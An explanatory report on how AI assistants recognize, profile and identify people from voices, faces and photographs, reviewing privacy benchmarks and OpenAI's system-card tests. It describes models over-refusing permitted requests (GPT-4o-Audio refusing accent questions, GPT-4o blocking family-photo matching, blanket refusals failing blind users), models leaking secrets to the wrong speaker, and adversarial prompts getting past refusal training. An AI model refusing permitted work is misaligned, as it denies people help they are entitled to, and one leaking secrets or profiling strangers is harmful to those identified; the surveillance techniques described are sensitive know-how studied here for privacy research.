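Most open models scored about 50% on the second and third levels, which is no better than guessing. The table gives the stronger systems' accuracy in English. In the first column, Gemini 2.0 Flash received text with correct speaker labels instead of audio.

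| Level | Gemini 2.0 Flash, labeled text | Gemini 2.0 Flash, audio | Gemini 2.5 Pro, audio | Kimi-Audio after training, audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 79.9% | 81.4% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 66.1% | 76.1% | 83.9% |
| 3 | 85.2% | 55.5% | 66.3% | 77.6% |

When the wrong person asked, Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed the secret about 23% of the time on the second level and 31% on the third. The voices in the main test were synthetic, but results on 586 recordings by 18 volunteers were similar. The trained Kimi-Audio's accuracy on the second level also fell from 83.9% to 77.5% when the wrong person had a voice like the owner's.

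Wang and colleagues' figures cast doubt on their conclusion that the main barrier is common-sense reasoning rather than voice processing. When Gemini 2.0 Flash had to work out for itself what was private, it lost eleven points with audio but only three with labeled text. It also did worse with audio on the first level, where it didn't need to know who was asking, so speech seems to make even simple rules harder to follow.

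A test of this kind of privacy can mislead if it ignores who is asking. *AudioTrust* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 models would repeat details such as bank account numbers from a conversation. On average, the models refused 30% of the requests, and 64% when the prompt told them to protect privacy. But a model's score also rises when it refuses the account's owner. The benchmark also tests whether models infer personal traits from voices, which it treats as separate from recognizing a particular person.

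### Assistants that remember and keep listening

Many good uses of speaker recognition involve a few people who can agree to it. If one person sets a timer for pasta and another sets one for laundry, an assistant has to tell their voices apart to answer a question about "my timer". Captions for a deaf user can label people "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" until they give their names. Surveillance usually involves people who have not agreed, and often a much longer list of possible names.

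A developer could therefore let people register their voices and treat everyone else as unknown. Wang and colleagues object that every possible speaker would have to register, and that strictly separating users' histories would make a shared assistant less useful. Those are real drawbacks, but a guest rarely needs the family's private information, and the assistant can still set a timer for someone it doesn't recognize.

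Remembering every voice would also cause more mistakes. At its equal error rate, ECAPA-TDNN wrongly accepts a different speaker 0.89% of the time. If a system with that error rate compared a new voice with each stored one, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false match would rise from about 2.6% with three wrong candidates to about 83% with 200.

Memory also weakens OpenAI's distinction between identifying people by their words and by their voices. If a visitor says "I'm Anna", the assistant may use her name because she gave it. But if it stores her voice with the name and recognizes her a month later, it has identified her by sound alone. A full-duplex model listens continuously, so during a call it can also hear people near the phone who never chose to use it. Hearing a voice doesn't mean storing it, and OpenAI's GPT-Live card doesn't indicate that the model builds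 voice profiles. The card also includes no score for speaker identification.

Companies that store voices may also have legal duties. Illinois requires informed written consent before a company collects someone's voiceprint, and lets people sue for violations. A family can consent when it sets up an assistant, but a dinner guest will not have done so. He et al. note that it is unsettled whether a model's learned associations count as voiceprints. Facebook won a related case about face data, in which compliance would have required consent from everyone in any uploaded photo.

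He and colleagues argue for the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that each part of a system should get only the information it needs. A pronunciation tutor needs the sound of a voice, but an assistant that switches on lights can work from a transcript. Training a model to refuse is simpler and keeps its other abilities, but their experiment showed that users can easily get around refusals. For a shared household assistant, a separate program could check the voice and pass on only the transcript and a label such as "registered user 2". The labeled-text test in VoxPrivacy comes close to this design, although a real voice check would sometimes attach the wrong label.

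## What do models infer about strangers from a face or a voice?

An assistant that cannot name a stranger can still describe them. A user might ask how old a caller is and how much they earn, or what personality someone in a holiday photo has. The user doesn't need a labeled sample or a database of names to ask these questions.

In OpenAI's terms, "who is more dangerous?" and "how intelligent is this speaker?" are requests for ungrounded inferences, while "what accent is this?" is a request for sensitive trait attribution. For voices, OpenAI also lists personality, occupation, religion, politics, sexual preference, gender identity, attractiveness and criminal history as ungrounded inferences.

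### Refuse or hedge?

GPT-4o should refuse questions such as how intelligent a speaker is, but cautiously answer questions such as what accent the speaker has. If a recording cannot show how intelligent somebody is, careful wording won't make the answer reliable, and "possibly below average" is still an insult. A question about an accent can have a correct answer, and an actor preparing for a role has a good reason to ask it. Hedging lets the model respond while warning the user that the answer may be wrong.

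The two categories also carry different risks. For ungrounded inferences, OpenAI worries about allocative harm, such as losing a job or a loan, and representational harm, which means reinforcing a demeaning picture of a group. For sensitive traits, it names surveillance and worse service for people with certain voices. Hedging does little to prevent surveillance, because someone sorting recorded calls by nationality learns just as much from "based on the audio, they sound Iranian" as from "they are Iranian".

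OpenAI's boundary is also not firm, because software can predict some of the supposedly ungrounded traits better than chance. The kind of harm depends on whether the guess is right. If a recruiter asks how clever an applicant sounds and the model wrongly marks her down for a regional accent, she may lose the job to a stereotype. A correct guess can be invasive, as when an employer learns from an employee's voice that he has an illness he had kept to himself. A guess about gender identity can do harm either way, by misgendering a transgender person or by revealing to a stranger that they are transgender.

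When a trait is rare, even a model with good average accuracy can be wrong about most of the people it flags. If 1% of callers have an illness, and a model correctly classifies 90% of both the ill and the healthy, about 92% of the callers it flags as ill are healthy.

OpenAI's examples for voices don't mention age or health, although the company had trained GPT-4V to refuse questions about the age of people in photographs.

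### OpenAI's scores

In OpenAI's test of GPT-4o on audio, correct behavior rose from 0.60 in an early version to 0.84 in the released one. The released model therefore still mishandled about one request in six, but the score does not show how. It pools two behaviors, refusing ungrounded inferences and hedging on sensitive traits. Let w be the share of test questions that GPT-4o should refuse, r the rate at which it refuses them, and h the rate at which it handles the others properly. Then

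0.84 = w × r + (1 − w) × h

OpenAI published only a combined score for the questions GPT-4o should refuse and the ones it should answer. If half the questions called for a refusal, the share it correctly refused could be anywhere from 0.68 to 1. At 0.68, GPT-4o would be judging speakers' intelligence or politics in nearly a third of the requests it should refuse, while at 1 its only fault would be clumsy answers about accents. OpenAI avoided this problem in its speaker identification test by reporting the two kinds of request separately.

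For images, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4V refused 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences after safety training. Only half of the answers met its standard for a short, plain refusal, up from 7.5% before. The 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini added a harder version of the test:

| Requests for ungrounded inferences from images | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
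| Adversarial | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Both o4-mini and o1 failed on about one in 20 plain requests and almost one in five adversarial ones. The card does not describe the adversarial prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much skill it took to write them. It also doesn't report how often the models refused allowed questions about people, such as what somebody is wearing.

The grading can be hard. OpenAI gives "what job does she have?" as an example of a question that a picture alone "typically" cannot answer, but if the woman is standing at an operating table with a scalpel in her hand, "surgeon" is a well-supported answer.

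### Ordinary photographs

The surroundings in a picture can reveal a good deal even when nobody is in it. In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) collected images, mostly of rooms and belongings, that people had posted on Reddit under pseudonyms. They labeled what they could work out about each poster, using web searches to help, and dropped any label that the poster's comments contradicted, which left 554 labels.

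GPT-4V matched 77.6% of the labels, and the best open model, CogAgent-VQA, matched 66.4%. Only 9.7% of the labels came from pictures that showed any part of a person, and GPT-4V still matched 76.4% of the rest. The job cost $12 and took five minutes, compared with about 40 hours of human work.

Tömekçe and colleagues recorded a label only if they could infer it from the picture themselves. These percentages therefore show how often GPT-4V agreed with a patient investigator on pictures that contained clues, not how often photos in general reveal personal details about their owners. Some of the groups are also small. The 77.4% for occupation is 24 out of 31.

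Refusal rates in this study were much lower than OpenAI's 100%. GPT-4V declined 54.5% of the questions when asked plainly and 1.2% when the researchers presented the task as a game. The first rate was most likely low because OpenAI had trained GPT-4V to refuse ungrounded inferences about people in pictures, and most of these pictures had no people in them. Many open models refuse even less often. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, RTVLM, in which they often disclosed personal data.

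A photo album contains more clues than a single picture. In *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected ten images from each of 251 volunteers, who also supplied the true answers for 12 traits. They prompted models directly and also built a system called HolmesEye, in which a vision-language model describes each picture and compares pictures in groups of three. A language model then combines the clues and prompts for any missing details. The table gives percentage scores for some of the traits.

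| Trait | GPT-4V (Tömekçe and colleagues) | GPT-4o (Liu and colleagues) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Liu and colleagues) | HolmesEye with Claude (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 94.5 | 86.3 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Age | 74.4 | 80.2 | 85.6 | 96.1 |
| Occupation | 77.4 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 94.3 |
| Income | 46.3 | 73.2 | 79.1 | 93.6 |
| Education | 77.8 | – | – | – |
| Has a partner | 69.2 | – | – | – |
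| Health | – | 78.4 | 81.1 | 87.8 |
| Personality type | – | 54.3 | 59.2 | 70.2 |

Income seems to have become far easier to guess within a year, but the scoring probably explains much of the jump. Tömekçe and colleagues gave credit only for the right income category. Liu and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses on income and six other traits. Suppose there are five income levels, with equal numbers of people in each, and the score is

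score = 1 − |guess − truth| / 4

On such a scale, a model that always answered "level 3" without looking at the pictures would score 70% on average, only slightly below GPT-4o's 73.2%.

The personality scores have a similar problem. The volunteers gave their Myers-Briggs types, which consist of four letters with two options each. A random guess gets two letters right on average, so if the grader counted matching letters, guessing would score about 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models under test, graded the answers on personality, age and occupation.

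The pictures may also have made the task easier. Liu and colleagues asked the volunteers to choose photos that subtly reflected their traits, and some volunteers supplied similar public images instead of their own. Fifty human judges averaged 75.5% and took more than three times as long as HolmesEye with Claude, which scored 90.5%. This comparison is stronger evidence than the raw scores because people and models saw the same pictures. When Claude was prompted directly, its score rose from 62.2% with five pictures per person to 79.7% with ten. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) calls this kind of leakage compositional, since harmless pictures can add up to a detailed profile.

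People can try to protect a picture before posting it. *PrivMark* (2026) makes small changes to an image's pixels that steer models away from describing a trait. It warns against presenting the method to users as a privacy guarantee, because an attacker who knows about the changes may find a way around them.

### Recordings of voices

The largest of these voice tests is *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It uses 22,064 clips, mainly from public lectures. Most of the labels are facts stated outright in the speakers' biographies, while those for weight and health come from other datasets. Thirteen models answered questions about eight traits. Results are given as percentages, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

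| Trait | Nine open models, average accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy | GPT-4o-Audio, accuracy | GPT-4o-Audio, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.9 | 93.9 | 4.3 | 63.4 |
| Accent | 25.9 | 54.1 | 6.5 | 54.4 |
| Age | 30.5 | 38.6 | 2.6 | 25.9 |
| Health | 42.9 | 45.0 | 34.7 | 20.2 |
| Weight | 25.0 | 39.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Income | 25.9 | 34.6 | 0.1 | 94.2 |
| Social stratum | 26.6 | 47.2 | 15.3 | 49.3 |
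| Education | 14.5 | 9.2 | 20.7 | 65.0 |

OpenAI's division fits these results badly. OpenAI lists gender identity among the things a voice cannot show and uses accent as its standard example of something a voice can show, but models usually recognize gender and often get accents wrong. The comparison is a little unfair, since random guessing gets gender right half the time and there are many more accents to choose from. A person's recorded gender can also differ from their gender identity, and a model will tend to fail for people whose voice and identity don't match in the usual way.

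The results for income and class are much less convincing. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-Flash scored 61.2% on income but only 8.0% on social stratum. A model that could infer wealth from a voice should do reasonably well on both. It may have often given the same income answer, which happened to be common among the labels.

To check that the models were using sound, Wang and colleagues also tested them on transcripts, and accuracy fell below chance. They conclude that the information comes from the voice. But a model that always guessed, without any information, would score at about chance. A lower score suggests that the models declined to answer or gave unusable answers, so the transcripts may contain more clues than this test shows.

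GPT-4o-Audio refused far more often than most of the other models, and its real rate of non-answers was probably higher still. It was recorded as answering 36.6% of the gender questions, but it was right on only 4.3% of all of them, or about 12% of those it supposedly answered. A model trying to choose between two options would do much better, so many of those answers must have been evasive. The refusals also followed OpenAI's policy unevenly. Income and social stratum are nearly the same question, but GPT-4o-Audio refused one 94% of the time and the other 49%. HearSay treats its refusal of more than half of the accent questions as good protection, but those refusals are mistakes under OpenAI's own policy.

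Asking capable models to reason step by step raised their accuracy on accents by 22.1%. *The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite effect in an older, weaker model, Qwen2-Audio. The model correctly identified a speaker's accent as Scottish, but when also asked to explain its reasoning, it answered American and cited the "z" in "zoo".

That earlier study tried to build whole profiles from several clips. Its system, Gifts, uses Gemini 1.5 Pro to infer traits from the audio, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate questions for Gemini about the evidence and merge the results. On 80 profiles, Gifts averaged 86.7% across 12 traits, including 87.5% for income, 82.9% for occupation and 95.7% for marital status. Gemini alone averaged 76.9%.

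The 80 people are fictional. The researchers attached randomly chosen traits to real voices and added sound clips to suggest each trait, so the voices themselves had no connection with income or marriage. The test shows that models can detect planted clues, such as background noises. A second set used 40 characters from television dramas. Their writers and actors presumably made them sound the way audiences expect a rich or an uneducated person to sound, so a model can do well by relying on the stereotype.

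When language models guessed income or class wrong, they guessed too high more than 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues saw the same tendency with photographs. A lender who relied on such guesses might offer people more credit than they could repay, a less familiar harm than being taken for poor.

Adding noise built from speech sounds reduced Gifts' average to 46.2%. But the noise is also meant to stop people from understanding the recording, so it can hinder an eavesdropper but is no use on a phone call.

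### Emotions

OpenAI's examples for GPT-4o place emotion in neither category. In its GPT-4V card, the company had asked whether models should be allowed to infer emotions from pictures of people, and left the question open. Emotion is hard to classify because a photo or recording captures a person's expression but not the feeling behind it. For example, a photo of a woman smiling doesn't show whether she is happy in her job.

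Models can score high on emotion recognition when the test material is very easy. In the 2025 audio study, Wang and colleagues used recordings of 24 actors performing eight emotions on request. Qwen2-Audio classified 90.5% of the recordings correctly, where guessing would give about 11%. On dialogue from *Friends*, which is also acted but less exaggerated, the best systems in Billa's study scored only about 52%. The two tests used different models and labels, but the gap is a good reason to distrust claims about how an employee feels in an ordinary meeting. The 2025 study also used emotion as a stand-in for personality, which confuses a passing state with a lasting trait.

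Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble justifies this ban on the grounds that such systems are unreliable, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and intrusive where an employer or school has power over the person. Since the same date, the Act has also banned using biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, categories that overlap with OpenAI's list of ungrounded inferences.

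The emotion ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it does not apply to a program that analyzes only the words of an email. Pain and tiredness don't count as emotions, so the ban doesn't cover software that detects whether a pilot is drowsy. Software may also note that someone is smiling or whispering, unless the purpose is to infer how they feel. Elsewhere, emotion recognition is generally legal but falls into the Act's high-risk class, whose main duties have not yet taken effect.

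According to the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices (2025), a call center may not use voice analysis to track whether its staff sound angry, but the ban does not stop it from tracking whether customers do.

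## Can a general assistant recognize a private person's face?

A general assistant probably can't name a private person from their face alone. It can name people whose captioned photographs appeared often enough in its training data, and those are mostly celebrities. It can also compare a stranger's face with a picture that the user supplies, though less accurately than dedicated software. The developer decides separately whether to allow either use, so a high refusal rate shows that the model follows the developer's rule but doesn't show that it is unable to recognize faces.

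### How a name gets attached to a face

CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI introduced in 2021, learned to link faces with names without being trained to recognize faces. One of its two networks turns pictures into vectors, and the other does the same for text. OpenAI trained them on about 400 million captioned pictures from the web, adjusting both networks so that each picture's vector moved closer to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. If enough pictures of one woman have "Anna Berg" in the caption, the vectors for her face and her name end up close together.

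To name somebody with CLIP, a user supplies a photograph and a list of captions, such as "a photo of Anna Berg", and the software picks the caption whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the photograph's. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, tested this on about 8,000 pictures from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The most accurate model picked the right name 59.2% of the time from a list of 100 (guessing would give 1%), 43.3% from 1,000 (0.1%) and 42.2% from 2,000 (0.05%). The original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), described this performance as uncompetitive with products such as Google's celebrity recognition tool.

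Agarwal and colleagues predicted that as models improved, they would need fewer photographs of a person to learn to match the face to a name. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, measured how many it took. They gave CLIP models up to 30 photographs of an actor, a list of 1,000 names, and 21 phrasings of the caption. For each phrasing, they took the name the model chose most often, and they counted the actor as recognized if at least one phrasing produced the right name. In the smaller of two training sets, they controlled the number of captioned photographs of each actor.

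| Training data | Captioned photographs of the person | People recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million pairs | 25–50 | about 60% |
| 2.8 million pairs | 75 | over 95% |
| 2.8 million pairs | 10 | about 67% |
| 2.8 million pairs | 1 | 25% |
| 2.8 million pairs | 0 | under 2% |

The last row is reassuring for anyone whose named photographs never reached a training set. The test was also easier than identifying a stranger from a single photo taken on a train, because the researchers had up to 30 pictures to try and the right name was always on a list of options.

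The first row is less reassuring because plenty of people who aren't famous have 25 captioned photographs online, including local politicians, academics and amateur athletes. Most private people have fewer, and a caption like "me and the girls in Lisbon" doesn't name anyone. Hintersdorf and colleagues tested only actors, partly to respect other people's privacy, so we can't tell from their study how obscure a person must be before the models fail to recognize them. Among models trained on the larger dataset, bigger ones recognized more people, which fits the prediction by Agarwal and colleagues, but model size made no difference with the smaller dataset.

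Private people appear in this kind of data. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images. They estimated that its face-blurring tool had missed at least 100 million real faces, and that at least 136,000 of the images showed résumés. Anyone who downloads the collection can also turn the blurring off. A model is unlikely to learn a face from one résumé among billions of images. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so it is unclear which commercial models have used this collection.

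Developers could weaken the link between faces and names before training, instead of teaching a model to refuse afterwards. Captions in the 2.8-million-pair dataset already had names replaced with words like "actor", so Hintersdorf and colleagues had to add named pictures to run their experiment. Models trained on the larger collection performed similarly on its curators' benchmarks with and without blurred faces. Removing names looks better than blurring faces for an assistant that should still be able to tell a blind user that somebody is smiling.

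### Famous to whom?

A model that isn't given a list of names to choose from can be much better at recognizing some celebrities than others. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) tested InternVL3.5-14B, an open model, by asking who was in each picture. The model correctly named Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all four photographs of each. It recognized the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo in one of four, and Lionel Messi in none. It called Messi "Cristiano Ronaldo" twice, Chris Hemsworth (an actor) once, and Aaron Hernandez (an American football player) once. The prompt required the model to answer with only a name, which encourages guessing, although it answered "IDK" for two pictures of Ronaldo.

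If this model can mistake one of the most photographed men in the world for an actor, it can also mistake a stranger for a celebrity. That may be harmless when the celebrity is Chris Hemsworth, but it is worse when he is a convicted murderer, as Hernandez was.

A model may also recognize celebrities from one region but not another. In a very small test, *Benchmarking Large and Small MLLMs* (2025) found that the open model LLaVA-NeXT named five of nine Western celebrities but failed on Asian ones. It recognized Steve Jobs but not the Korean singer IU. *NAMESAKES* (2026) tested image generators on public figures from Wikipedia and found substantial differences in how the models memorize faces. One model's failure to recognize someone is therefore weak evidence that another model will fail too.

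### What a face recognition system does differently

A dedicated face recognition system can identify people without learning their names in training. Like speaker recognition software, it computes an embedding, which for faces is often called a template. Pictures of the same person give similar templates, even for people who weren't in the training data. The operator builds a gallery of templates with names attached, and to identify someone, the system searches the gallery for a sufficiently similar template.

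Adding a school nurse to a face recognition system's gallery takes one photograph and her name. To recognize her, a CLIP-like model would have to be retrained on captioned pictures of her, probably more than one. Whether a face recognition system can identify someone therefore depends on whether its gallery includes them, and hardly at all on how famous they are. Some face search engines build their galleries from the open web.

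Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, showed that the two kinds of system are easy to connect. Let a be a person's template from a face recognition system, and c the vector that a general model produces for the same photograph. They looked for a matrix W that converts one into the other:

c ≈ (a − μₐ)W + μ_c

where μₐ and μ_c are the average vectors of each kind. They chose W to make the squared error as small as possible over a set of training photographs. This takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor and needs no names or descriptions. For the experiments with names, they fitted W on pictures of 350 people and tested it on 150 others.

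The general model can process a converted template much as it would a picture. The researchers could search a gallery with phrases such as "a smiling young woman with blond hair", and could name well-known people without any gallery of named faces. They could also turn templates back into pictures, which matched the originals on 76–83% of seven features, such as glasses or a beard, compared with about 60% for unrelated faces. The pictures did not preserve fine details of identity.

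A thief who stole a database of unnamed templates could therefore identify the celebrities in it. The thief couldn't name the private people, because the general model never learned their names, but could still sort them by appearance.

### Comparing two photographs

A user with a reference picture can identify someone even if the assistant doesn't know any names. A man who wants to know whether a woman at his gym is the "Anna" from a dating site can upload a photo of her and the profile picture, ask if they show the same person, and learn her name if the assistant says yes.

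*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested whether more than two dozen open models could tell if two photographs showed the same person. Each dataset had 6,000 pairs, half of them showing the same person, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the best general model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and the stronger of two dedicated face recognition systems.

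| Dataset | What makes it hard | Qwen2-VL-7B | Dedicated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Ordinary web photographs | 93.3 | 99.8 |
| CFP-FF | Both faces seen from the front | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| CFP-FP | One face in profile | 86.9 | 98.3 |
| CPLFW | Very different poses | 75.3 | 92.1 |
| CALFW | Different ages | 72.0 | 95.5 |
| AgeDB-30 | Up to 30 years apart | 66.0 | 98.3 |
| Average | | 81.1 | 97.3 |

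On LFW, the general model made about 40 times as many errors as the dedicated system, even though their scores look close. On AgeDB-30, it was not far above guessing. *Face-Human-Bench* (2025) also found that general models came close to specialist ones on easy comparisons but did poorly on lookalikes, partly covered faces, and photos taken at different ages or in different poses. Many older models could not do the task at all. LLaVA-v1.5-7b scored 50.00% on all six datasets, the score a model gets by giving the same answer every time.

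Scores from another benchmark, *FaceXBench* (2025), don't belong in such a table because it uses multiple-choice questions, such as how many different celebrities appear in a set of pictures. As Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel point out, tests of dedicated systems only involve comparing two faces.

A yes-or-no answer also hides how confident a model is. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) asked nine open models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely two faces were to belong to the same person. Qwen2-VL-7B was again the best general model, with an equal error rate of 8.5% on the IJB-C dataset and 34.4% on RFW. FaceLLM-8B, which its developers had trained further on faces, had rates of 5.1% and 29.5%.

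The researchers attribute the difference between the datasets to the number of pictures. IJB-C has about 20 photographs or video frames per comparison set, and RFW has fewer than four. They averaged the model's ratings over every pairing, so with more pictures the errors partly canceled out. People are therefore at greater risk from a pursuer who has many photographs of them, such as a former partner.

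Even the better figure is not good enough for picking a face out of a crowd. If errors are independent, a false match rate of 8.5% gives about a 99% chance of at least one false match among 50 wedding guests. The method is also slow. Ten thousand comparisons from IJB-C took about 20 days on a powerful graphics processor, or nearly three minutes each, because the model had to examine so many pairs of pictures. At that speed, searching through a million people would take more than five years. A dedicated system is faster because it computes each template once and then only compares vectors.

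Error rates vary by race, but the pattern isn't consistent. In the 2025 benchmark, Qwen2-VL-7B was 76.7% accurate on white faces in RFW and 60.4% accurate on African faces, while the dedicated system scored 99.3% and 98.3%. On IJB-C, however, five of the eight models that gave usable ratings had their highest error rate on white faces. Öztürk and colleagues also warn that a very inaccurate model can look fair because it fails every group about equally.

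These results may understate what the leading commercial assistants can do. The tested models were small, and Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel left out commercial ones because the datasets' licenses did not allow their use. *Balancing Foundation Models and Trait-Specific Learning for Forehead-Crease Recognition* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found that they performed worse than specialized systems. But the task was to recognize people by the lines on their foreheads, so the result is weak evidence about how well these models recognize whole faces.

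Poor accuracy is a fragile protection, because developers can connect an assistant to a specialist face recognition model. *Face-Human-Bench* recommends that they do so for uses that require accuracy. The assistant would then match faces about as well as the specialist model does.

### What did OpenAI's face tests measure?

OpenAI's 2023 rule for GPT-4V restricted both asking who someone is and asking whether two pictures match, since either can reveal a name. The rule for voices looked less strict in practice, since GPT-4o answered almost every request to compare two speakers.

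OpenAI tested the rule on celebrities, including some from the CelebA dataset, on members of Congress, and on its own employees as stand-ins for private people. It reported that it could get GPT-4V to refuse requests to identify people more than 98% of the time and could lower its accuracy to 0%.

The 0% score means that the model had stopped giving answers, since a model that recognized nobody would still score about 20% by guessing among the test's five options. CLIP had already named many of the people in CelebA two years earlier, and GPT-4V could recognize Sam Altman before its release. The model very likely still had the knowledge to identify people, and a cleverer prompt might draw it out.

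Employees were a reasonable choice of test subjects because they can consent and OpenAI can check the model's answers against their real names. Testing with them can also reveal an important fault, where the model has learned to refuse only when it recognizes a celebrity and guesses freely about everyone else.

Employees of a well-known technology company are an unrepresentative sample of private people. They are more likely than most to have professional profiles, conference talks and press photographs online. If GPT-4V couldn't name them, it probably couldn't name a delivery driver either, but naming a few of them would be weak evidence that it could name the driver. The sample also includes no children and few elderly people.

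OpenAI published a single refusal rate for celebrities, politicians and employees combined, so readers can't tell how often the model refused to identify employees. If employees made up 10% of the test, for example, a combined rate of 98% could mean that the model refused every time for celebrities and politicians but only 80% of the time for employees. OpenAI's published chart of how well the model could name people from a single picture covers celebrities and politicians but not employees.

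The 2025 card for OpenAI's reasoning models splits the test by difficulty instead. The scores are refusal rates.

| Requests to identify a person | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Adversarial | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The adversarial version is much more useful because the plain one no longer distinguishes between models. It shows that a determined user could get past o1's training in almost one attempt in four, and past o3's in one in 20. If attempts were independent, a user who kept trying after refusals would have about a 40% chance of getting past o3's training at least once in ten attempts.

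It is unclear what "succeed" means, because OpenAI did not report whose faces it used or whether the names were right. Naming a senator and inventing a name for a passer-by would both count as failures. In the same card, OpenAI reported that o3 gave false information on 33% of written questions about public facts about people, and o4-mini on 48%. A user who gets a name from o4-mini and then asks about that person may get both a wrong name and a false biography.

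### Do other models refuse?

GPT-4o also declined to match faces in an outside test. In *MMPB* (2025), a benchmark for personalized assistants, the model received a labeled reference picture of a person and had to say whether that person appeared in another image. It answered "Unknown". This refusal fits OpenAI's rule, but it also blocks harmless uses such as sorting one's own family photographs.

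*MMPB* reproduces an explanation, apparently written by GPT-4o, claiming that Claude and Gemini also avoid face identification and that simple examples in a prompt cannot bypass the restriction. A model's description of its competitors' training is poor evidence of their policies. The claim about bypassing is also doubtful, because o1 often failed OpenAI's adversarial test.

Microsoft has taken a similar approach to OpenAI's. It blurred faces in its Bing chatbot, and *Benchmarking Large and Small MLLMs* attributes the poor answers of its small open model Phi-3-Vision to a policy of blocking human faces. Among other open models, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-NeXT tried to name people when asked, and Qwen2-VL compared thousands of faces. Someone whom ChatGPT refuses can download one of these models and run it privately, where no company can watch for misuse. For now, its answers would be less reliable,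 and it probably couldn't correctly name a private person.

### The case for naming people

Much of the harm from a blanket refusal falls on blind and low-vision people. Testers of Be My AI, the photo-description app built on GPT-4V, wanted descriptions of their own appearance and of the people they met or came across in social media posts. Sighted people get this information by looking around the room or in a mirror. One tester wrote that descriptions of family members, including those who had died, were "incredible".

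OpenAI partly accepted the argument. It planned to let the app describe faces without naming anyone, and said it hoped someday to find a way for blind people to identify others as sighted people do. It also asked publicly whether its rules should give visually impaired users special consideration.

Describing a person without naming them is a good compromise when the user already knows the person. "A woman with short gray hair and red glasses, waving at you" may be enough for a blind man to recognize his sister, and a similar description of a stranger tells him little beyond what other people nearby can see. But the compromise conflicts with another of OpenAI's rules, because GPT-4V also refused most questions about traits such as age and race. A description that doesn't distinguish a child from an old person isn't much use. Descriptions also don't help the user identify a colleague when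 several people in the room look similar.

A small gallery would work better for that situation. A blind user could register friends and colleagues who agree to it, and a dedicated face recognition program on the phone could compare new faces only with theirs. Shorter lists produce fewer false matches. At one false match per thousand comparisons, a stranger would match one of 20 registered friends about 2% of the time. With a general model at the 8.5% error rate found on IJB-C, that would rise to 83%. The app would still have to scan the faces of people who had not consented, but it could discard the scans at once and would not have those people's names.

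Letting only blind users ask an assistant to name strangers is harder to justify. A company would have to check who is blind, which is intrusive, and a blind person can misuse a stranger's name as easily as anyone else. The small gallery avoids both problems because it limits which people the assistant can name, no matter who asks.

Other users object to refusals to identify historical and public figures. In *Person identification evaluations*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one user called it perplexing that GPT-4V would not recognize prominent public figures, especially dead ones. Another asked who would decide where prominence begins, and argued that the simplest and most effective rule is to identify nobody. OpenAI had raised the same question in its 2023 system card, with the mathematician Alan Turing as its example.

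The reply is strong for living people. A senator at a podium is a public figure, but a photograph of her outside a clinic may reveal something private, so the model would have to consider the setting as well as the face. Local politicians and people who went viral once are hard to classify as public or private.

The privacy concern is much weaker for Turing, who died in 1954. A developer could let the assistant name only historical figures on a fixed list, much as Google limited its celebrity tool to a set group. The model would sometimes mistake a living stranger for someone on the list, but that error would not reveal the stranger's name. A student who asks about a portrait in a textbook would get an answer.

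## How does a photograph of a stranger lead to a name?

An assistant can help identify a stranger without recognizing their face. The picture may show a name, or contain enough clues for a web search to find one. A separate face search engine can also match the face, and the assistant then only has to read the results. Training a model to refuse the question "who is this?" may not prevent these uses, because the user may not need to ask it.

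### Clues around the face

Vision-language models can read a name badge or the number on a football shirt just as they read a menu. A full name on a badge settles the matter. Other clues only shorten the list of candidates, but their effects multiply. If a fraction f₁ of N people fit the first clue, a fraction f₂ of those fit the second, and so on, the number of people left is

N × f₁ × f₂ × …

Suppose a photograph shows a cashier in a city of a million people. Her uniform belongs to a supermarket chain with 2,000 employees there, her branch employs 60 of them, and her name badge reads "Marta". Probably only one of the 60 is named Marta. A model can use all of these clues without recognizing her face.

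An ordinary reverse image search looks for copies of a picture. If one of them appeared in a local newspaper, the caption may name everyone in it. A face search engine such as PimEyes compares faces instead, so it can find other photographs of the same person.

Developers can't simply forbid models to use such clues. Reading a badge aloud helps a blind person at a conference, and tracing a news photograph to its source is ordinary fact-checking. OpenAI accepted similar reasoning for voices when it let GPT-4o name a speaker whom the recording explicitly identifies. The reasoning is weaker for pictures, since people who introduce themselves have chosen to share their names, while a cashier may wear a badge only because her employer requires it.

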